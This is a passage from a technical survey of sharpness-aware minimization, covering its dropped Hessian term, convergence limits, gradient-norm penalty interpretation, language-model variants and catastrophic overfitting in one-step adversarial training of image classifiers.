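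SAM's perturbation v = ρg/‖g‖ also has constant length, but it points along the gradient at w, while the proof needs it to point along the gradient at w + v. Where the two gradients differ in direction, the second term survives. Writing ĝ for g/‖g‖ and H for the Hessian at w, the term that SAM drops is

(ρ/‖g‖) · H(I − ĝĝᵀ)∇L(w + v)

The matrix I − ĝĝᵀ removes the part of a vector that lies along ĝ. For small ρ, the gradient at the perturbed point is about g + ρHĝ, and removing the part along ĝ deletes g completely. What remains is about

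(ρ²/‖g‖) · H(I − ĝĝᵀ)Hĝ

SAM's useful correction to the ordinary gradient, ρHĝ, is of order ρ. The missing term is much smaller than this correction while the gradient is large. But ρ stays fixed as training converges and ‖g‖ shrinks, so the missing term can grow until it dominates. The missing term disappears when ĝ is an eigenvector of H, because the gradients at w and w + v then point the same way, at least to this order.

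Input attacks in the max norm do not have this problem. FGSM uses only the signs of the input gradient, and a small change in the weights usually flips none of them, so the attack's derivative with respect to the weights is zero except where a sign flips and the attack jumps. The same holds for PGD with sign steps. The missing term therefore comes from SAM's Euclidean ball, in which the perturbation changes direction continuously with the gradient.

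The simpler version of SAM, with v = ρg, omits a different term, about ρHg. The full derivative is about g + 2ρHg, while the gradient at the perturbed point is about g + ρHg. Omitting the term acts like halving ρ, which users tune anyway, and the term shrinks along with the gradient. The omission also explains the factor of ½ in Luo and colleagues' penalty on ‖g‖².

### The bowl near its minimum

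In the earlier example, with loss ½(10a² + b²) and ρ = 0.1, the balance changes closer to the minimum. The point (0.01, 0.1) lies in the same direction from the minimum as (0.1, 1) but a tenth as far away, so g is a tenth as long and v is the same.

| | At (0.1, 1) | At (0.01, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient SAM keeps | (1.71, 1.07) | (0.81, 0.17) |
| Term SAM drops | (0.225, −0.0225) | (2.25, −0.225) |
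| Full derivative of the one-step loss | (1.93, 1.05) | (3.06, −0.05) |
| Exact gradient of the worst-case loss | (1.87, 1.05) | (1.09, 0.11) |

At the farther point, the full derivative approximates the exact gradient better than SAM's shortcut does, with an error of 0.06 compared with 0.17. At the nearer point, the full derivative's error is 1.97 and the shortcut's is only 0.29. Most of this difference is in length, since both directions are off by 6 or 7 degrees but the full derivative is nearly three times too long. With a learning rate of 0.05, a step along the full derivative from (0.01, 0.1) raises the ordinary loss from 0.0055 to 0.107, while the SAM step raises it to 0.009.

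The full derivative correctly differentiates the loss at the one-step perturbation, but that loss is the wrong function to minimize. Close to the minimum, it is about ½ρ² times the curvature along ĝ, so it depends mainly on the gradient's direction. A tiny change in the weights can change that direction a lot, which is why the derivative is so large. The quickest way to reduce this loss is to turn the gradient towards the flat direction b, which makes the search miss the sharp direction without making the bowl any flatter. At (0, 0.1), for instance, the gradient points exactly along b, and the one-step search finds a loss of 0.02, although the true maximum within the ball is 0.056.

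That point also has a tie of the kind Latorre and colleagues described. Because the bowl is symmetric, there are two worst perturbations, one towards positive a and one towards negative a. Their gradients are about (0.99, 0.11) and (−0.99, 0.11), and stepping against either gradient raises the worst-case loss. The shortest weighted average of the two gradients is (0, 0.11). SAM's shortcut gives (0, 0.2), which happens to point in the same direction.

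A bowl with two weights shows only what can happen. It has no batches and a single minimum, so a network near the end of training may not behave like it.

### Keeping the term in a real network

The missing term requires the product of the Hessian with a vector, which standard software can compute without building the whole matrix. Foret and colleagues checked the term's effect by training a WideResNet-40x2, a smaller network than those in their main tests, on CIFAR-10 with and without the term. They compared the directions of the two updates throughout both training runs.

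During the first half of training, the cosine of the angle between the updates with and without the term was very close to 1, so the term had little effect. The updates differed more nearer convergence. The network trained without the term reached the lower test error, and Foret and colleagues called the reason "quite unclear".

The growth of the term as ‖g‖ shrinks plausibly explains the divergence. The difference in test error is harder to explain. The shortcut follows the exact gradient more closely near the bottom of the bowl, but this may not account for the difference, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that a more accurate inner maximization did not noticeably improve test error. The ablation covers only one small network and one dataset.

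In *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, Wen, Ma and Li (2022) study SAM with full-batch gradients. They prove that considering either the single-step search or the dropped derivative alone leads to misleading conclusions about SAM's local behavior, but that the two approximations together "accidentally" produce the intended reduction in sharpness.

The bowl helps show how two errors can cancel. The one-step loss alone is lower where the gradient points in a flat direction, but SAM's actual updates tend to turn the gradient toward sharp directions. With a learning rate of 0.05, repeated SAM steps from (0.1, 1) end up jumping between about (0.033, 0) and (−0.033, 0). The gradient there points along a, the sharpest direction, so the one-step perturbation is the exact worst case and the missing term is zero. Where there are many minima, this tendency could favour those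 whose sharpest direction is less sharp.

Another possible explanation is how software computes second derivatives. A ReLU unit has two straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, which automatic differentiation misses. A gradient taken a finite distance away can reflect the change in slope. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) compares SAM with methods that add an explicit penalty on the gradient, and finds that SAM is less sensitive to the choice of activation function. If the missing term is also sensitive to this choice, Foret and colleagues' ablation may have tested an incomplete version of it, since WideResNets use ReLU units. Repeating the ablation with a smooth activation function would help settle this.

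Some newer work improves the perturbation instead of restoring its derivative. *Gradient-Energy Guided Block-Wise Perturbations for Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) points out that SAM's v is the best choice for a linear approximation of the loss but generally not for a quadratic one, where the best v depends on the curvature as well as the gradient. Improving the perturbation fits Danskin's theorem better, because the missing term goes to zero as v approaches a unique exact maximizer.

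### Convergence with a fixed radius

The jumping in the bowl raises the question of whether SAM converges. Earlier convergence proofs assumed either that ρ shrinks during training or that v = ρg, so that the perturbation shrinks with the gradient. In practice, ρ is usually constant and SAM divides the gradient by its length. Si and Yun (2023) analysed this version in *Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima*.

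On strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as much as some bowl, full-batch SAM approaches the minimum if the learning rate η is small enough for the number of steps T. The remaining excess loss falls roughly as 1/T², and Si and Yun prove that no choice of η or ρ can guarantee a faster rate. Without the division by ‖g‖, the rate is exponential. In the bowl, the width of the jumps is proportional to ηρ when η is small, and the excess loss is proportional to the square of that width. A learning rate proportional to 1/T therefore leaves an excess loss proportional to ρ²/T².

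On non-convex losses, full-batch SAM can settle at a point where the gradient is not zero. Si and Yun's example is a sine wave in one weight, with a period of 1.2ρ. If the weight starts just to the right of a minimum, the perturbation moves it uphill by ρ, over the next peak and most of the way down the other side. The slope there is negative, so the update pushes the weight away from the minimum. The weight settles 0.2ρ to the right of the minimum. In general, their bound on the average squared gradient contains a term β²ρ², where β is the largest curvature, and more training does not remove this term.

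SAM fails to minimize the ordinary loss in this example because the perturbation is too long for a single gradient to give a reliable direction. The missing derivative has no effect, since with one weight no direction is perpendicular to the gradient and the dropped term is always zero. The exact SAM objective would not favour the minimum either, because every interval of radius ρ contains a peak of the wave, which makes the worst-case loss the same everywhere. No other method could therefore do better than SAM on the objective it was designed for.

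Random batches make convergence harder even on convex losses. When the same batch supplies the perturbation and the update, as in standard SAM, Si and Yun construct a strongly convex loss on which SAM stays at least ρ/6 from the minimum forever. Two thirds of the time, SAM draws an example whose own loss is concave over the relevant range. The perturbation overshoots the maximum of that example's loss, and the gradient on the far side moves the weight back towards the maximum. The resulting excess loss is of order ρ². For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, a similar construction traps SAM at a point where the excess loss can be arbitrarily large, whatever the value of ρ.

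These are worst cases constructed to make the algorithm fail, so they do not predict how far from a minimum a real network stops. Failing to converge can also be useful. Si and Yun ran full-batch SAM on the loss (xy − 1)², which is zero everywhere on the curve xy = 1. Gradient descent and SAM without the division by ‖g‖ both stopped soon after reaching the curve. Standard SAM kept moving along it towards (1, 1), the flattest minimum.

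## Sharpness-aware minimization as a penalty on the gradient norm

In Si and Yun's last example, standard SAM kept moving along a curve where the ordinary loss is zero. Something other than the ordinary loss must cause that movement, and the simplest candidate is a penalty on the length of the gradient.

### From the worst case to a penalty

The linear approximation behind SAM's perturbation also gives a formula for the worst-case loss:

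max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + v) ≈ L(w) + ρ‖∇L(w)‖*

where the star marks the dual norm. For SAM's Euclidean ball, this is the gradient's ordinary length. The same approximation turns adversarial training in the max norm into ordinary training plus ε times the L1 norm of each example's input gradient. To first order, both methods penalize a gradient of the same loss, one with respect to the weights and the other with respect to the inputs.

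SAM's update also matches this penalty. By the chain rule, the gradient of ρ‖g‖ is ρHĝ, and SAM's step adds the same correction to g, apart from terms of order ρ².

On the bowl ½(10a² + b²), the SAM gradient is exactly g + ρHĝ, because the gradient of a quadratic loss is linear. At (0.1, 1) with ρ = 0.1, g is (1, 1) and ρHĝ is (0.71, 0.07), so the SAM gradient is (1.71, 1.07). But the penalized loss is 0.691, while the loss at SAM's perturbed point is 0.719. The difference, ½ρ²ĝᵀHĝ, comes from the curvature along the gradient.

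### Penalty strength and step length

Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, started from the penalty and arrived at SAM. They minimize L(w) + λ‖∇L(w)‖, whose gradient is g + λHĝ. To avoid computing second derivatives, they estimate Hĝ from two gradients a distance r apart:

Hĝ ≈ (∇L(w + rĝ) − g)/r

Substituting this estimate gives a weighted mix of the two gradients:

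(1 − α)g + α∇L(w + rĝ), where α = λ/r

With α = 0 this is ordinary training, and with α = 1 it is SAM with ρ = r. SAM's radius therefore sets both the strength of the penalty and the distance over which the algorithm measures curvature. Zhao and colleagues tuned the two separately and obtained these test error rates, averaged over five runs on CIFAR and three on ImageNet:

| Network and dataset | Standard | SAM | Mix |
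|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3.53% | 2.78% | 2.52% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 18.99% | 16.53% | 16.02% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 23.64% | 23.16% | 22.87% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 21.97% | 21.02% | 20.53% |

The ImageNet runs all lasted 100 epochs, so standard training used about half as much computation as the mix. In Foret and colleagues' experiments, 200 epochs of standard training reduced ResNet-50's error to 22.3%, so for that network the mix may be no better than longer standard training.

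The mix also had an advantage over SAM because it was tuned more. On CIFAR, Zhao and colleagues tried five radii for SAM, then kept the best one and tried nine values of α for the mix. On a quadratic loss, the mix with r = 0.1 and α = 0.8 equals SAM with ρ = 0.08, a radius they didn't try for SAM. But if only the penalty strength λ mattered, halving r would double the best α. On WideResNet-28-10, the best α was around 0.7 or 0.8 at both r = 0.05 and r = 0.1, so the distance r between the points where the two gradients are taken seems to matter as well.

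Values of α below 0 or above 1 worked badly. A negative α rewards large gradients, and every such run failed to converge. When α was above 1, the test error jumped as the gradient norm eventually collapsed towards zero. A small gradient is therefore not enough for good generalization, since the gradient is also small on a plateau where the loss is high.

Like SAM, the mix needs two gradients per step. *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* (2025) reduces this computation by applying the penalty to only a few layers, chosen during training.

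### Sharpness at a minimum

The first-order approximation breaks down at a minimum of the training loss. The gradient is zero there, so the penalty is zero at every minimum, however sharp. The worst-case rise in the loss then depends on the next term in the expansion:

max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + v) − L(w) ≈ ½ρ²λ₁

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Adversarial training does not have this problem to the same degree. Because each example has its own input perturbation, the first-order input penalty disappears only if every example's input gradient vanishes.

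Zhuang, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Gap Minimization Improves Sharpness-Aware Training*, call the rise in the loss the surrogate gap. They point out that SAM minimizes the sum of the ordinary loss and this gap, so a sharp minimum can have a lower SAM objective than a flatter one if its ordinary loss is low enough. For example, with ρ = 0.1, a minimum with zero ordinary loss and λ₁ = 20 has a worst-case loss of 0.10, while a flatter minimum with an ordinary loss of 0.08 and λ₁ = 6 has a worst-case loss of 0.11. This objection matters less for networks that can fit their training data perfectly, because their best minima all have nearly the same ordinary loss.

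Adding the gap as another penalty can backfire, because reducing the gap may raise the worst-case loss. Zhuang and colleagues' method, GSAM, avoids this conflict. It splits the ordinary gradient g into a part along SAM's gradient and a perpendicular part g⊥, then updates the weights with

w ← w − η(∇L(w + ρĝ) − αg⊥)

where α now sets the size of the correction. The added step along g⊥ raises the ordinary loss but leaves the worst-case loss unchanged to first order, so the gap between them narrows. At (0.1, 1) on the bowl, g⊥ is about (−0.17, 0.27), so GSAM moves farther than SAM along the steep direction a and less far along b. The correction needs no extra backward pass. On ImageNet, it improved the accuracy of ViT-B/32, an image classifier built on the transformer architecture, by 3.2 percentage points over SAM and 5.4 over the standard optimizer AdamW.

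### Three measures of sharpness

In *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, Wen and colleagues distinguish three measures that discussions of SAM often treat as one. The SAM objective uses the worst direction in the ball, the algorithm perturbs the weights along the gradient (the ascent direction), and the proof of the generalization bound starts from a random direction. For small ρ, minimizing each measure selects a different kind of minimum:

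| Measure | Selects minima with the smallest | Rise in loss for the bowl, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst direction | largest eigenvalue | 0.05 |
| Ascent direction | smallest non-zero eigenvalue | 0.005 |
| Average direction | sum of eigenvalues (the trace) | 0.0275 |

Ascent-direction sharpness is taken as the lowest value found just beside the minimum, because the gradient is zero at the minimum and so has no direction there. An optimizer that minimized this measure accurately would approach the minimum along the direction with the smallest nonzero curvature, without accounting for the sharper directions.

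Full-batch SAM nevertheless lowers the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, λ₁. Wen and colleagues prove this assuming that ρ and η are small and that the minima form a smooth connected surface. In the first phase, SAM follows the ordinary gradient to within a distance of order ηρ of that surface. The second phase lasts on the order of 1/(ηρ²) steps. During it, the gradient lines up with the Hessian's top eigenvector, and SAM moves along the surface in the direction that lowers λ₁ fastest.

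They illustrated the difference with a loss function of four weights, F₁x² + F₂y², where F₁ and F₂ depend on the other two weights and F₁ is always larger than F₂. The loss is zero wherever x = y = 0, and F₁ and F₂ set the curvature there. Full-batch SAM found the minimum with the smallest F₁, while gradient descent on the ascent-direction loss found the one with the smallest F₂. When each term was treated as the loss of one example, per-example SAM minimized F₁ + F₂.

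When a network with one output fits an example exactly, the loss on that example curves in only one direction, as in the two-weight model. The largest and smallest non-zero eigenvalues of that loss's Hessian are therefore the same, and averaging this value over all examples gives the trace of the full Hessian. The theory is incomplete for the batch sizes used in practice, because different batches can have different top eigenvectors and the gradients cannot always align with all of them at once.

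### Bouncing across a ravine

Bartlett, Long and Bousquet (2022), in *The Dynamics of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, explain how SAM can reduce curvature without computing it. On a quadratic loss with a small enough learning rate, they prove that SAM almost always ends up jumping between two points on either side of the minimum. The points lie along the steepest direction, at a distance from the minimum of

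d = ηρλ₁/(2 − ηλ₁)

For the bowl with η = 0.05, this gives the jumps of 0.033 to either side of the minimum described earlier. SAM does not settle because the gradient penalty ρ‖g‖ has a kink at the minimum, like that of |x| at zero, so its slope stays large however close the weights get.

If the curvature varies from place to place, the jumps also produce a slow drift. Consider a ravine with the loss ½c(s)x², where x is the distance from the floor, s is the position along it, and c(s) is the curvature across it. SAM jumps between x = d and x = −d, and each time computes the gradient a further ρ up the side. The component across the ravine changes sign from one step to the next, but the component along the floor does not. With c′ for the rate at which the curvature changes along the floor, that component is

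½c′(d + ρ)² = ½c′d² + c′dρ + ½c′ρ²

Each step therefore moves the weights a little towards the part of the ravine where c is smaller. The first term on the right comes from the ordinary loss, the second from the gradient penalty, and the third from the second-order term that the penalty omits. With c = 10, ρ = 0.1 and η = 0.05, they account for about 6%, 38% and 56% of the drift. As the learning rate shrinks, so does d, and the third term accounts for nearly all of the drift. The gradient penalty is therefore poor at predicting which minimum SAM reaches, even though it describes SAM well where the gradient is large.

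The drift is slow. If c falls by 1 for each unit of distance along the floor, SAM needs more than 2,000 steps to move one unit. Bartlett and colleagues prove a similar result near smooth minima in any number of dimensions, for steps that start from one of the two points of the cycle. In one of their simulations, the ravine widened away from the minimum, but its floor also rose. Gradient descent went to the minimum, while SAM drifted to a wider part of the ravine with a higher loss. They leave open how this drift affects test accuracy.

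### Correcting the direction of the perturbation

These accounts of full-batch SAM depend on the gradient lining up with the top eigenvector. Luo, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, found that the two often line up poorly in real training. They extended the analysis of SAM with random batches to order ρ² and found that, on average, the updates follow the gradient of

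L + ρ·(average of ‖g‖) + ½ρ²·(average of ĝᵀHĝ)

Here g and H are computed on one batch, the averages are over batches, and the last term is differentiated with ĝ held fixed. If ĝ is close to the top eigenvector of the batch's H, the last term is about ρ²/2 times the largest eigenvalue. Otherwise, SAM reduces the curvature along the gradient.

Their algorithm, Eigen-SAM, periodically estimates the top eigenvector and adjusts SAM's perturbation by adding the eigenvector's component perpendicular to the gradient. At the point (0, 0.1) on the bowl, SAM perturbs the weights only along the flat direction b. The top eigenvector lies along a, so Eigen-SAM also perturbs the weights along a.

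It is less certain that λ₁ is the right target. Luo, Truong and colleagues support choosing it with a generalization bound that contains ½kσ²λ₁, where k is the number of weights and σ² is the variance of random noise added to each weight. But to second order, this noise raises the loss on average by only ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian. The trace is at most kλ₁, and usually far smaller in a network with a few sharp directions, so a bound based on the trace would be tighter.

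### Activation functions and the penalty

Even where the first-order approximation is accurate on paper, a penalty computed with exact second derivatives can behave very differently from SAM. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi, in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, trace the difference to one part of the Hessian. Let z be the network's raw outputs and J the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights. Then

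H = Jᵀ(∇²L with respect to z)J + Σₖ (∂L/∂zₖ)∇²zₖ

The first part, the Gauss-Newton matrix, is the curvature the loss would have if the outputs were linear in the weights. The second part, which Dauphin and colleagues call the nonlinear modeling error, comes from the network's curvature. Many analyses drop it because it vanishes when the network fits its data exactly.

The activation function strongly affects this second part. Software doesn't account for the kink in ReLU, so it computes zeros for much of the matrix. GELU, a smooth function with a similar shape, has a usable second derivative. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 reached 76.8% accuracy with either function without a gradient penalty. Strengthening the penalty raised accuracy with GELU up to a strength of 0.1 but lowered it with ReLU over a similar range.

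They then changed only the second derivative. In one version of ReLU, they kept the usual output and first derivative but had the software use a smooth bump around zero as the second derivative. With the penalty, this version did nearly as well as GELU. GELU with its second derivative set to zero did about as badly as ReLU. Since neither change affected the network's outputs or ordinary gradients, this is strong evidence that the missing second derivative caused the failure.

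SAM worked with both activation functions because its second gradient reflects ReLU's kinks, though this comparison averaged only two runs. Zhao and colleagues could likewise improve ReLU networks with a gradient penalty because they estimated Hĝ from two separate gradients instead of using the faulty second derivatives.

The split also matters for average-direction sharpness. Adding random noise to the weights penalizes the trace of the whole Hessian, and Dauphin and colleagues found that this barely improved accuracy. Penalizing only the trace of the Gauss-Newton part raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. The two traces are equal when a network fits its data exactly, so the difference in accuracy must arise earlier in training, which Wen and colleagues' theory does not cover.

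### Spurious flatness in language models

SAM has been much less successful at training language models from scratch. Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, trained small transformers to predict the next token in C4, a large collection of web text. With the same number of steps, SAM gave a higher validation loss than AdamW, despite needing twice as many gradient computations.

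To find out why, they split the penalty's gradient, Hĝ, using the same two parts of the Hessian. The Gauss-Newton part, or logit part, changes the penalty through the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The other part changes it through the function that the network computes. In image classifiers, the two parts were similar in size for most of training, but in language models the logit part dominated after the first few steps. The two parts also tended to point in opposing directions, so following the logit part could work against the other.

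As in image classifiers, overconfidence alone can make a language model look flat, because it shrinks the logit part. With two possible tokens, the curvature of the loss with respect to the logits is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to one of them. This product is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99, even if the model has chosen the wrong token.

Singh and colleagues' remedy, Functional-SAM, takes the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits at the original weights and backpropagates it through the network at the perturbed weights. SAM uses the perturbed weights for both steps. Functional-SAM takes the same compute as SAM but removes the logit part to first order. They also tried preconditioning, which rescales each weight's perturbation using the gradient statistics that AdamW already keeps. For a model with 2 million non-embedding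 weights, the validation loss was 3.90 with AdamW, 3.91 with SAM, 3.88 with Functional-SAM, and 3.86 with Functional-SAM plus preconditioning. These differences are small, but random variation between runs affected only the fourth decimal place.

A larger model, with 23.9 million weights, shows how misleading the largest eigenvalue can be:

| Method | Validation loss | Largest eigenvalue | Trace |
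|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.69 | 10.6 | 4,898 |
| SAM | 3.71 | 2.7 | 3,325 |
| Preconditioned SAM | 3.66 | 5.6 | 3,183 |
| Preconditioned Functional-SAM | 3.63 | 6.2 | 2,687 |

SAM had by far the smallest top eigenvalue but the worst validation loss. A method such as Eigen-SAM, which reduces that eigenvalue more directly, might therefore make the loss even worse in this setting. The trace is a better predictor of validation loss because it ranks the three versions of SAM correctly, but it still wrongly ranks SAM ahead of AdamW.

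The improvement persisted in larger models. With 1.2 billion weights and a training set scaled to the model's size, preconditioned Functional-SAM reached a loss of 2.61, compared with 2.63 for AdamW. SAM's training broke down numerically at this size. In shorter runs, gradually raising ρ prevented the breakdown, but SAM only matched AdamW's loss of 3.08, while preconditioned Functional-SAM reached 3.05.

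These comparisons all give each method the same number of steps, so the SAM variants used about twice as much computation as AdamW. Training for longer with AdamW may be a better use of the extra computation. For a model with 118 million weights, preconditioned Functional-SAM lowered the loss from 3.28 to 3.25 in the shorter runs. AdamW alone reached 3.12 in the longer runs, which used roughly twice as much text.

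## One ascent step or many, in inputs and in weights

SAM and adversarial training with FGSM both search for the worst perturbation with a single gradient step. This can fail completely on inputs, where a network may lose all its robustness to PGD within an epoch while still resisting FGSM. In SAM, which perturbs weights, a single step works about as well as several.

### Catastrophic overfitting

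In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this collapse catastrophic overfitting. The network's accuracy against PGD falls to zero even on the training images, so it has overfit to the attack rather than to the data.

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked one such run, training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, its test accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy against FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Before the collapse, average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so one step was enough to find perturbations nearly as harmful as PGD's.

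FGSM finds the exact worst case if the input gradient is the same everywhere in the ball, which makes the loss linear there. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close the gradient is to constant by computing the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the ball around it. This average, called gradient alignment, dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch of the collapse.

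Training with FGSM lowers the loss where the single step lands, but does not directly constrain the loss along the way. Suppose the loss is 8t(1 − t) after a fraction t of the FGSM step. The loss is increasing at t = 0, so FGSM takes the full step to t = 1, where the loss is zero. PGD with steps a quarter as long reaches the maximum of 2 at t = ½. Wong and colleagues saw signs of this in a collapsed network, where PGD tended to change each pixel by less than ε. On a robust network, the changes were mostly close to ε.

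Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that even a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters can collapse. One filter became an edge detector that greatly amplifies fine noise, and setting it to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not trace the collapse of deep networks to particular filters.

### Random starts and gradient alignment

Wong and colleagues found that starting FGSM from a random point in the ball often prevents the collapse. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and tested it with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts:

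| Training attack | Step size | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy against PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 min |
| FGSM, random start | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 min |
| FGSM, random start | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 min |
| FGSM, random start | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 min |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 min |

They suggested that random starts help by exposing the network to perturbations from the whole ball. Plain FGSM uses only the corners, where every pixel changes by exactly ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving each PGD perturbation to a corner before training on it. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so the greater variety of perturbations does not explain why random starts help.

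They argue that a random start helps because it shortens the perturbation, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. A random start followed by a step of 10/255, clipped to the ball, gives a perturbation about as long on average as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. With early stopping, plain FGSM at 7/255 reached 45.4% robust accuracy, and FGSM with random starts reached 45.6%. The same explanation accounts for the failure at 16/255 in the table. A step of that size, 2ε, ends at a corner of the ball wherever it starts, so the random start doesn't shorten the perturbation.

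*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers another explanation, that random starts help a network recover once it begins to collapse. In its experiment, FGSM training without random starts stayed robust overall if a few batches of PGD followed each collapse. This is compatible with the first explanation, which concerns how often the collapse happens rather than how long it lasts.

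Random starts only postpone the problem. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, they extended the range in which FGSM training works from ε = 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero. Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty on poor gradient alignment to the training loss:

λ(1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η)))

where η is a random point in the ball and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They compared it with other methods on CIFAR-10, training for 30 epochs without early stopping and averaging robust accuracy over five runs:

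| Training method | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, random start | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 48.4% | 9.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.0% | 33.2% |

The standard deviation for two-step PGD at 16/255 was 14 percentage points, which suggests that some runs collapsed and others did not. A second step therefore makes the collapse less likely but does not rule it out. GradAlign prevented it in all these settings, but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM because it has to differentiate a gradient. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) simplified GradAlign to just adding random noise to the image, and found that this also prevents the collapse by making the loss more nearly linear.

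The pattern was different on ImageNet, where plain FGSM did not collapse at ε = 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, but FGSM with random starts fell to 0.1% robust accuracy at 6/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat these runs with other random seeds, so this exception may not be reliable.

### Newer explanations and remedies

One-step training can now nearly match PGD training in robust accuracy. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) retrained more than twenty methods under the same conditions and tested them with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.5% robust accuracy in 7,027 seconds. NuAT, a one-step method that penalizes differences between the outputs for clean and altered images, reached 50.1% in 2,937 seconds. GradAlign is no longer an attractive choice, since it reached only 48.0% and took 5,612 seconds. The benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the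 best validation accuracy against PGD, which partly hides collapses in robust accuracy during training, and plain FGSM still scored 37.3%.

The remedies are varied. *SORA* (2026) groups them into methods that add randomness, adapt the step size or regularize the loss. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, keep the weak attack and replace the loss on the altered image. Let z be the network's raw outputs for the original image and Δ the change that the attack causes in them. Their loss is

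L(z) + Δ·∇L(z) + ¼‖Δ‖²

where ∇L(z) is the gradient with respect to the outputs. This is never lower than the cross-entropy loss on the altered image, because the curvature of cross-entropy with respect to the outputs is at most ½. Minimizing it penalizes large changes in the outputs, and You and Lee report better robustness when they add it to existing one-step methods. It still evaluates the network only where the attack lands, so the bound covers that perturbation and no others.

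The cause is less settled. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens a collapsed network to one with a backdoor, which responds to a trigger pattern in its input. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network loses almost all the features shared between classes, but that loss could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

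Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, looked for the cause of catastrophic overfitting in weight space. Pan trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM and saved its weights and their running average every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy against PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on original images rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy against PGD throughout.

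Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The FGSM training loss varied by no more than 7.5% along the way, but accuracy against PGD fell by 69–77% of its initial value. Reversing the change would therefore do little to lower the training loss. The result also shows that the loss under a weak attack can be flat in a direction that destroys robustness to a strong one.

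It is less clear whether training drives the network into this region or, as Pan argues, the weights merely drift there. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's four-filter network, the FGSM loss fell during the collapse, which suggests that training drove the collapse. Pan followed the benchmark's protocol, which uses strong label smoothing (training towards less than full confidence in the right class). The smoothing narrows the differences in loss and may explain part of the disagreement.

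Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy against PGD drops too far. On CIFAR-10, the underlying one-step method collapsed in half of its runs without resets and in none with them. It reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as PGD training with averaged weights. Resets did not fix plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too.

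### More ascent steps on the weights

Foret and colleagues tested the same shortcut in weight space. They trained a WideResNet with one, two, three or five projected gradient steps in SAM's inner maximization, with 20 runs for each setting. Sharpness here is the rise in the training error rate on the current batch, in percentage points:

| Ascent steps | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-10 sharpness | CIFAR-100 test error | CIFAR-100 sharpness |
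|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.77% | 0.17 | 16.72% | 0.82 |
| 2 | 2.76% | 0.82 | 16.59% | 1.83 |
| 3 | 2.73% | 1.49 | 16.62% | 2.36 |
| 5 | 2.77% | 2.26 | 16.60% | 2.82 |

The sharpness estimates probably rise because more steps make the search more thorough, not because the solutions are sharper, since each run's estimate seems to come from its own search. For most of training, one step found nearly as high a loss as several did, and extra steps found clearly higher losses only near convergence.

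The test error hardly changed. On CIFAR-100, several steps gave a statistically significant improvement of only about 0.1 percentage points, while five steps need six gradients per update instead of the two needed for one step. The small improvement agrees with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 2022 finding that a more accurate search did not noticeably improve SAM.

### The direction of SAM's gradient

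Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, try to explain why one step works and why more steps add so little. They argue that the gradient computed at the perturbed weights, when applied at the original weights, points more closely toward the highest loss in the neighbourhood than the ordinary gradient does, so stepping against it moves the weights more directly away from that high loss.

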